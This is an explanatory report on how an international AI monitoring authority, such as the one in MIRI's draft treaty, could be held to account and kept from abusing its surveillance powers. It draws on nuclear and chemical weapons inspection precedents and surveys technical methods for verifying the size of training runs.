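# Accountability and checks on an international AI monitoring authority

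## What would an international AI monitoring authority do, and what would hold it to account?

An international AI monitoring authority would be an organisation that states create by agreement to monitor large-scale computing and to make or apply rules on AI development. None exists yet, but since 2023 researchers, company founders and UN officials have proposed several, most of them inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some would hold AI developers everywhere to common safety standards. The strictest would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely.

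An international AI monitoring authority could do little without intrusive powers. Its staff might enter private data centres, read the training code of rival companies and, under some plans, forbid a line of research. States give comparable powers to tax inspectors and police forces, but courts, elected ministers and newspapers help hold those officials to account. An international organisation is subject to much less of this oversight, so its founders would have to write most of the checks into its charter.

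*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, divides an international AI agreement into three parts: rules (what the parties promise), an institution that enforces the rules and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. The survey covers only the mechanisms, not legal or sovereignty problems. Accountability depends mostly on the institution, but also on the mechanisms, because a meter on the power cable reveals far less about a company than an inspector can learn by reading its code.

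### Why compute is the usual target

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well on a large body of data. Training requires algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). Algorithms and data fit on a disk and can cross borders unseen, but chips need a building, electricity and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues, in what has become the standard case for governing AI through compute, that outsiders can detect compute, count it and deny people access to it, and that only a handful of companies make the hardware.

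In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how the supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The paper acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Finding chips that have already been sold is harder, especially in small numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

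Compute also serves as a proxy for a model's abilities, which regulators would like to limit but no one can reliably predict before training. But a developer can calculate the size of a training run in advance. Proposals usually set their thresholds in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

A compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^21 five years later, some 243 times less. If the authority kept its threshold fixed, increasingly capable models would fall below it. The authority could keep lowering the threshold, which would bring smaller and smaller computers under inspection, or it could restrict research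 into better algorithms. Either way, a body that started by counting chips would have a reason to widen its powers, whatever its staff intended.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most capable AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of an agency on that model the next month. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposed an organisation that would certify whether each state regulates its own developers properly. Other states would refuse certain trade with uncertified states, and international officials would seldom deal with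 companies directly. A more cautious 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and left an agency with powers of verification and enforcement for later, if the risks grew.

Calls for international oversight of AI have continued. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal for the UN to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, and for the United States and China to begin talks immediately to establish a first version by 2028. In September 2026, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious disease and must now do the same for AI. The same week, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general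 called for regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

Each of these plans would give an authority some or all of these powers: keeping a register of chips, inspecting data centres, approving or refusing large training runs, restricting research and reporting violations. Inspection is the closest to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable today, but notes that visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them. The same paper says that the most demanding audits, with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

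Governments discussed controls on AI in 2026, but none of the talks or declarations described here gives anyone a right to enter a data centre. The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November (closely matching statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). At the UN, a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July, where a new scientific panel published its preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected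 any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, soon to leave office, asked states for a multilateral framework by next year with independent, credible oversight (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

### The MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted and published in November 2025 sets out detailed powers for such an authority. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The MIRI draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example, call its numbers guesses and concede that the political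 will for it does not exist.

Two organs run the coalition of member states. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy and the budget and decides on inspections of suspected sites. It acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, a staff organisation under the Council, tracks chips, coordinates checks on how their owners use them, sets the boundaries of restricted research and collects the intelligence that states choose to share. The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research for up to thirty days.

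| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible carve-outs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of models older than the agreement | Banned |
| Clusters of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

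The cluster limit helps enforce the compute limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit would be poorly suited to forbidden training. The ban covers training on a scale that was already common by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above the threshold by then.

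Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Its government has already entered the company's chips in a register, with serial numbers where they exist, and updates the register at least every 90 days. Before training starts, the government reports the run to the Technical Body and opens all the code and data to supervised inspection. American and Chinese inspectors check on site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side can withhold consent. The inspectors may not take data out of the building. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. After training, it may test the finished model.

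Other articles grant broader powers. The Technical Body approves transfers of AI chips, and factories it cannot monitor must stop making them. It also classifies sensitive AI research as controlled or banned. To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations, and the Technical Body could have researchers' employment monitored. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, up to 20 times a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, a term that covers sabotage, seizure and military force.

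The draft interferes less with running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much by their own work. They expect that controls on running models, if needed, would be more invasive than controls on training. Their judgement of what existing models can do looks like the part of the draft most likely to be overturned by later progress. If it is wrong, the authority would be pushed towards monitoring people's everyday use of AI.

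An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, structured the authority differently. It accompanied the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, each with one vote, and a fifteen-member Council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency's own staff would have carried out the inspections. The November version dropped the conference of parties and gave much of the verification work to the United States and China, with which the Technical Body must share everything it receives or generates. Little has changed since then. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same thresholds, as does the conference version that Scher and colleagues published under the same title in July 2026.

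### The bodies it would resemble

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

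The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It verifies the destruction of declared weapons and inspects chemical plants. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty takes its structure from the OPCW's three organs: a conference of all members, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The MIRI draft takes its short-notice "challenge inspections" from the convention.

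The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless runs the worldwide network of seismic and other sensors that the treaty provides for. It sends the data to member states, which decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

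The test-ban organisation is the mildest of these models because it only gathers and circulates measurements, which gives it fewer ways to wrong anyone than a body that also licenses, forbids and accuses. The MIRI draft goes furthest and, unlike the IAEA, would restrict what researchers may study.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), add that the judgement needs standards which both sides recognise. An accountable monitoring authority would therefore have to explain its conduct to others who can judge it by recognised standards, and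 it could face consequences if it fell short of them.

Under the MIRI draft, if the Technical Body concludes that its methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that chips are doing nothing prohibited, the owner must switch them off. Suppose the staff are mistaken and the chips were running a hospital's software. A duty to explain would require the staff to tell the owner in writing what they had failed to verify. A standard would fix how much assurance is sufficient. Consequences might include an order to restore power, compensation, or the dismissal of a careless inspector. The draft's fifteen articles give the owner none of these. They do let either Council member veto the decision, so the owner's best hope is a government that can persuade Washington or Beijing to use its veto.

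The owner's difficulty is that the authority answers to somebody else. Grant and Keohane distinguish two views of who may demand an account. Under the delegation view, the right belongs to those who handed over the power, here the member states, which create the authority and can rewrite its mandate. Under the participation view, it belongs to the people whom the power affects. For an AI authority, these would include cloud customers, chip makers and the researchers being monitored, of whom Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 at the top AI companies alone. If the dangers are as grave as MIRI believes, they include everyone else too, since a missed violation would harm people who have no dealings with the authority, which gives outsiders an interest in its competence as well as its restraint.

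Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart gave the second view a legal form in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that many international bodies now make rules and decide cases as government agencies do, but without the administrative law that binds domestic agencies. Global administrative law studies how far the same principles can apply to international bodies: openness, a hearing for those affected, reasoned decisions, legality and review by another body. These principles are demanding for an inspectorate that works at short notice with secret information, but they can be adapted. For example, an inspector can give reasons after a surprise visit without having announced it beforehand.

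Accountability to member states is awkward in arms control because the members are also the ones being inspected. A government that can punish inspectors for a mistake can also punish them for a correct finding. More accountability to states can therefore mean worse verification, which is one reason to ask who would hold each check and how they would want to use it.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the centralisation of chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. But they argue that the present course is worse, because whoever first builds an obedient superintelligence might hold unrivalled power, with perhaps one to ten people in control. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as domestic safeguards. If their comparison is right, it is a strong reason to have an authority, but it does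 much less to settle the design, since a government could accept the argument and still choose a badly checked authority.

### Why elections, courts and the press reach it weakly

Voters who dislike what the authority does can vote against their government, which may then instruct an ambassador who speaks for one member among many. Under the MIRI draft, most members would have no seat on the Council, and China, one of the two that would, holds no competitive national elections. Parliaments can refuse to ratify an agreement, but they have less control afterwards, particularly where a small council can amend the text by itself. Most parliaments would not control the authority's funding either, because under the draft only Council members pay into the regular budget. National courts may also be unable to hold the authority to account, because international organisations usually have immunity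 from suit there.

Domestic law would still provide some check on the work that states carry out. The MIRI draft relies on each state to find its own chips, penalise its own researchers and set up an agency to do this, and a citizen could take that agency to court where the country's law allows it. In the United States, Scher and colleagues point out, a government that seized chips to centralise them might have to pay compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The judge in such a case could more easily examine the actions of the officer who carried out the order than the international finding behind it.

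Journalists would face secrecy in nearly all of the authority's work, and much of it would be legitimate. Inspectors would see trade secrets, personal data and perhaps military computing. IAEA staff already have confidentiality duties and face criminal penalties for leaks. MIRI notes that details of the Technical Body's tests on new models would stay secret by default, unless the Director-General thought release necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Intelligence shared with the authority would be restricted more tightly. Under the "third party rule" common among intelligence services, recipients may not pass information on without the consent of the agency that supplied it, and Scher and colleagues observe that this may prevent sharing even with oversight bodies. The authority might therefore be unable to show its own reviewers a foreign satellite image or intercepted call that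 it had acted on.

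## How could its powers to watch computing be abused?

Much of what the authority knew would have to stay secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to notice if somebody misused the information. The possible harm depends on what the records contain and who receives them.

### What the authority would learn, and who would receive it

Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would receive operators' declarations of what their chips are doing, the chip register, and the code and data of monitored training runs. Training data can include medical files, bank records and classified documents, so Scher and colleagues propose logging who looks at it.

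Article IX extends the monitoring from machines to people, through employment checks and through interviews and audits by American and Chinese officials. It covers anyone who has worked on a restricted topic and anyone now working in an "adjacent" area, a term the draft leaves governments to define. Auditors could be stationed even in organisations that no longer do AI research. The number of people affected would depend on how broadly the authority applied the article.

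| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About a million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues estimated the figure of 5,000 by counting 2,708 named contributors to six AI models, then allowing for companies that don't list contributors. The hardware figure includes all employees, although only a small share do core technical work. For chip-making, Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals.

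Under Article X, all of this goes to the United States and China, and the Technical Body may not filter or withhold any of it. MIRI's earlier treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more restrained. Its Article X contained no such duty, and its Article IX left interviews and audits to the agency's own staff. But it would have provided for monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

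The unfiltered rule has a serious argument behind it, since neither Washington nor Beijing would rely for its security on a summary by international staff, who might miss a violation or conceal one. But the rule conflicts with other promises in the draft. Article X also protects the identity of whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai reports a secret Chinese training run to the Technical Body. Under the unfiltered rule, the report goes to Beijing, and nothing in the text exempts the engineer's name. Article XIII promises that states will not gain access to models they did not train, yet the Technical Body can demand copies of those models and must pass on whatever it receives.

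### What governments could do with the records

The most obvious abuse is stealing secrets. A French company that wanted approval for a training run would have to show its methods to officials from the two countries where its main rivals are based. Armies and intelligence agencies also run large clusters, and an inspector might learn what they compute. The draft allows lighter inspection of sites that matter to national security, so it protects governments' secrets better than companies'.

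Individuals have less protection than either. A list of several thousand people with rare skills, with their employers and interview records, would help a government recruit, threaten or detain them. The draft lets a researcher's "home state" oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but it does not define the term, so China might be the state responsible for protecting a Chinese dissident working in Toronto. The penalties could also be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

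Officials also tend to find new uses for powers they already have. The US government used a law about business records in terrorism investigations to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this. Officials could likewise use a chip register to enforce trade sanctions or collect taxes. The MIRI draft allows for a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. Council members might be tempted to use it in an unrelated dispute.

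A government could also use the system against its own people. Every member state would have an agency that knew who the country's AI researchers were, and would have gathered the country's large clusters into facilities it could watch. Rulers who disliked an encrypted messaging service could order its chips shut down and cite an international duty. The draft would also leave them free to run existing AI models, including for mass surveillance.

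### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The best-documented case of this kind of abuse comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq hid many of them, and UNSCOM needed aerial photographs and intercepted messages to find them. The UN had nobody trained to interpret such material, so UNSCOM borrowed equipment and specialists from governments. David Kay, who led early inspections, said of the arrangement in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), "it was always a bargain with the devil. Spies spy."

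UNSCOM itself started some of the eavesdropping. Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks, officials told Time. The inspectors wanted to hear how Iraq moved its weapons. But the organisation that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so listening to it also revealed information about his security. Rolf Ekeus, who then headed UNSCOM, briefed Security Council members about this in early 1997, he recalled in a Washington Post article reposted by CASI, a British campaign against sanctions on Iraq. The United States also installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information about weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

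A separate American operation, unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate, seems to have taken place without UNSCOM's knowledge. In 1996 American technicians installed a system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. They hid antennas in the system to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, which cites a Washington Post report of March 1999.

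The evidence is stronger for the interception that UNSCOM had requested than for the hidden antennas. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that the Clinton administration confirmed the interception and that its officials called the resulting intelligence a by-product of the inspections. The antenna story came from unnamed US officials. A White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Ekeus and Richard Butler, who succeeded him in 1997, both denied knowing about the antennas.

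People involved still disagreed in 1999 about whether the information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. Ritter told Frontline that bombs had hit sleeping quarters in Tikrit that only his team could have identified. Butler doubted it, because the Pentagon had so many other sources.

The affair lost UNSCOM the credibility it needed to return to Iraq, though it did not directly end its access. Iraq had expelled the American inspectors as spies in 1997 but let them back, and it stopped all inspections in August 1998, five months before the newspapers published the details. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Security Council set up a replacement, with France, Russia and China abstaining, as The Washington Institute describes. Kay blamed Iraqi obstruction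 for undermining UNSCOM, but thought Ritter's public revelations had finished it off. UN weapons inspectors did not go back until November 2002.

A UN panel that reviewed Iraqi disarmament in early 1999 wanted inspections at least as intrusive as before, but it advised UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, Springer reports. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, American and Chinese officials would carry out much of the inspection, and their governments would be entitled to the Technical Body's findings, so they would not need to collect them covertly. One advantage over the arrangement in Iraq is that two rivals would see the same material and neither could secretly profit from it alone, though companies and researchers in other countries would have to trust both governments.

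### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has made similar charges against the IAEA, on much weaker evidence. In June 2025 sources told Iran's Fars news agency that classified Iranian messages to the IAEA had secretly reached Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. One of the documents Iran released appears to be a planning memo for a university panel discussion. The Jerusalem Post identified others as public records of visits by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General.

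That month Grossi in turn accused Iran, saying the agency had "conclusive evidence" that it had collected and studied the agency's confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Iraq also spied on inspectors in the 1990s, when its agents bugged their hotel rooms and offices, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. States under inspection want inspectors' files, as do their enemies. Still, Grossi's charge does not settle whether anyone at the agency leaked to Israel.

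Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Over the next ten days Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, sent Grossi four letters, which the agency circulated in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). In them Eslami accused Grossi of inaction and complicity but not of leaking, a charge Iranian officials have since made openly. Al-Alam, an Iranian broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that Iran had told the board that leaks had made sabotage possible. In November Eslami accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency.

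The accusation remains unproved, but the suspicion makes it harder for inspectors to return. Iran still keeps them out of the sites bombed in 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran's main stated reason is American threats of further attack, but that it has also written to the agency about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. An inspectorate must be able to show that it did not leak. The access logs in the MIRI draft would help, but only for files that stayed inside the Technical Body. Once two governments held full copies, the logs could not show which of the three had leaked a secret.

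### Bostrom's case for surveillance, and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general argument for preventive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been helpful or mixed, but a "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, a few people among billions would do it, and punishing them afterwards would not save their victims. Police in every country would have to stop almost every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He does not recommend building one, and he leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball.

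As long as dangerous AI needs thousands of scarce chips, inspectors can monitor buildings instead of people. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms may change this. If algorithms improved threefold each year, their limit of sixteen H100 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. In effect, their research ban would mean monitoring thousands of researchers to avoid having to monitor millions of home computers.

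Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, doubted that such a bargain could hold. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he argued that a lasting pause would need ever stricter enforcement as chips and algorithms improved, and eventually something close to a world government. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, went further in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He said that people's default answer to existential risks is one-world government, which for AI would mean logging every keystroke. The MIRI draft proposes nothing like that, but this is a good objection to what the authority could become if the research ban failed.

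A world authority might also be harder to remove than any national tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that freer neighbours have helped to undermine totalitarian states, and that a world government would have no neighbours. The MIRI draft keeps two rival powers at the top, which partly addresses this worry unless the two come to share an interest in controlling everyone else.

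Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the governments and companies that kept full access to them. This objection applies most strongly to schemes that let a chosen few build powerful AI. Under a general ban, nobody gets the stronger model, although the two Council members would still control the exceptions.

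*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that restrictions on who may have AI are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a single line of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how dangerous AI will become, an international monitoring authority would not be worth having whatever its safeguards, but if Scher and colleagues are right, resilience would fail.

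### Does a greater danger excuse weak safeguards?

Scher and colleagues respond to fears of authoritarianism by arguing that a few people in command of an obedient superintelligence would be worse. They also say that a halt would give people time to build better institutions, and that such powers have precedents, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

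This reply fits poorly with MIRI's own view that a superintelligence built with current methods would not obey anyone. On that view, a world without the authority would probably end in extinction rather than dictatorship.

Scher and colleagues compare having an authority with having none, but the strength of the checks on it also matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a permanent tyranny is 10 per cent with no authority, 4 per cent with a badly checked one and 1 per cent with a well-checked one. The badly checked authority is better than none, but it carries four times the risk of tyranny of the well-checked one. Anyone defending the weaker checks would have to show that stronger ones would let through enough secret AI projects to outweigh the three-percentage-point reduction in that risk.

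Some checks might well make violations harder to detect. If inspectors had to wait a month for a judge's permission, a developer could move the chips. Hiding a whistleblower's name from the accused government, by contrast, has almost no effect on detection and probably brings in more reports. The greater danger of superintelligence can excuse letting inspectors act without a judge's permission, but not failing to protect whistleblowers' names.

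The risk from weak safeguards also grows over time, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last decades. If the authority had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling into the hands of people who meant to abuse it, the chance over thirty years would be about 14 per cent. Those people would find the chips already gathered in known places and the experts on a list, which would help them if they wanted to build the forbidden system themselves.

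Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* takes the danger of unchecked technology seriously, but it also warns that building a system capable of "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. It suggests that several independent parties should have to consent before such a system can operate, and that each official should see only what a particular decision requires. The MIRI draft partly meets the first condition because its Council acts by consensus, but the unfiltered rule in Article X violates the second.

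## Can compliance be verified while inspectors learn less?

Meeting Bostrom's condition that each official should see only what a decision requires is partly an engineering problem. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body must pass on whatever it holds, so a company's secrets are safest if the Technical Body never holds them. If its files contained only chip counts and the results of agreed tests, sharing them unfiltered with the US and Chinese governments would do much less harm. How much inspectors need to know depends on the rule they are checking, and they need surprisingly few facts to check a limit on the size of training runs.

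### Measuring a training run from outside

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for calculating the size of a training run when auditing the customers of cloud companies. The formula multiplies the peak speed of a chip, the share of that speed in use (the "utilisation"), the running time in seconds, and the number of chips.

Take a data centre with 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose that they train a model at 50 per cent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

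1,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP on the 24th day.

An inspector can establish most of this without touching a keyboard. Serial numbers on the racks give the number and model of the chips, and the model gives the peak speed. Electricity meters show how long the chips ran. Utilisation is harder to observe, and it matters, because below about 39 per cent the same month of training would be legal. The inspector can get round this by assuming the worst. Even at full theoretical speed, 389 chips could not reach the limit in 30 days, so a simple count clears a smaller site for that month. (Chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which would halve that number. Scher and colleagues assumed the faster speed when they estimated that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit; at 16-bit speed it would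 take four.)

The inspector also has to know what type of work the chips did. The 1,000 chips might have spent the month running an existing model to answer customers' questions, or training 150 small models, each below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

However, the inspector doesn't need to know the model's purpose, training data, funders or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to judge the size of the run. The MIRI draft requires the code and data anyway, partly so that inspectors can check for unapproved techniques, which is much more intrusive than measuring size.

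### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed plan for establishing what type of work AI chips have done. The operator of a data centre confidentially declares what its chips have done. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no undeclared chips are at work elsewhere. The scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat needs only one gap.

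Inspectors use "compute accounting" to check that the declared chips did nothing else. In the example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days supply 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the company declares one approved training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 337,000 chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation. The company has to explain the other 383,000, which would be enough for another 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. It might produce records of running a chatbot for customers. If it has no records, the inspectors have a reason to look further, although the company may just have used its chips inefficiently.

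This calculation depends on a good estimate of how efficiently the chips could have worked, but Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. They describe two alternatives. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, but the energy per operation changes with the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chip. Or they could check whether power use over time matches the pattern expected from the declared work, though an operator might learn to imitate that pattern. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from NVIDIA's H200 chips in which some training is hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

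The RAND paper describes six "layers" of verification: power and heat sensors, security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, could in principle catch a violation on its own. The last three, which depend on people, are the closest to ready, while an operator could probably still get round the technical ones. An authority founded soon would therefore rely most on those three, which intrude more on individuals than the technical layers do.

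### Testing secret data without reading it

A privacy-preserving computation can show whether a company's training data contained forbidden material, which meters cannot do. Suppose the company has a secret set of training data, and the authority has a secret list of documents about biological weapons that no model should learn from. Neither will show its files to the other. Both sides read a short program that compares the two sets of files and reports only whether anything matches. Each side then loads its files, encrypted, into a computer whose hardware will unlock them only for that program, so neither side sees the other's files. The computer prints "match" or "no match", with a digital signature showing that the agreed program produced the answer.

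The company could still cheat by loading a harmless file in place of the real one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose a way to prevent this, using a second data centre that both sides trust:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the company's own data centre, then monitor it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. As the chips work, the hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment" for the code, data and results. This is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but changing one character of the file would change the string. The authority receives the strings and the company keeps the files.
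3. The company later sends encrypted copies of the files to the second data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match the earlier ones, the files are genuine.
5. The computers run the agreed tests. The authority can keep some of its questions secret, so that the company cannot prepare for them.
6. Both sides receive the results, and the computers delete the files.

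For the run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one test would calculate the number of operations from the code and report only that the run exceeded the limit.

The commitments can come from security features in the AI chips or from separate equipment on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. To confirm that the files describe real training, the computers can repeat parts of it. In the method of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a protected area of a processor loads a saved copy of the model from some point in training, checks it against the recorded string, repeats the next few steps and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. The check returns only "pass" or "fail".

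Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million, and Harack and colleagues warn that a verifier could design its questions to extract more than the agreement intended. The charter would therefore have to limit how many tests the authority may run, as well as what each test reports.

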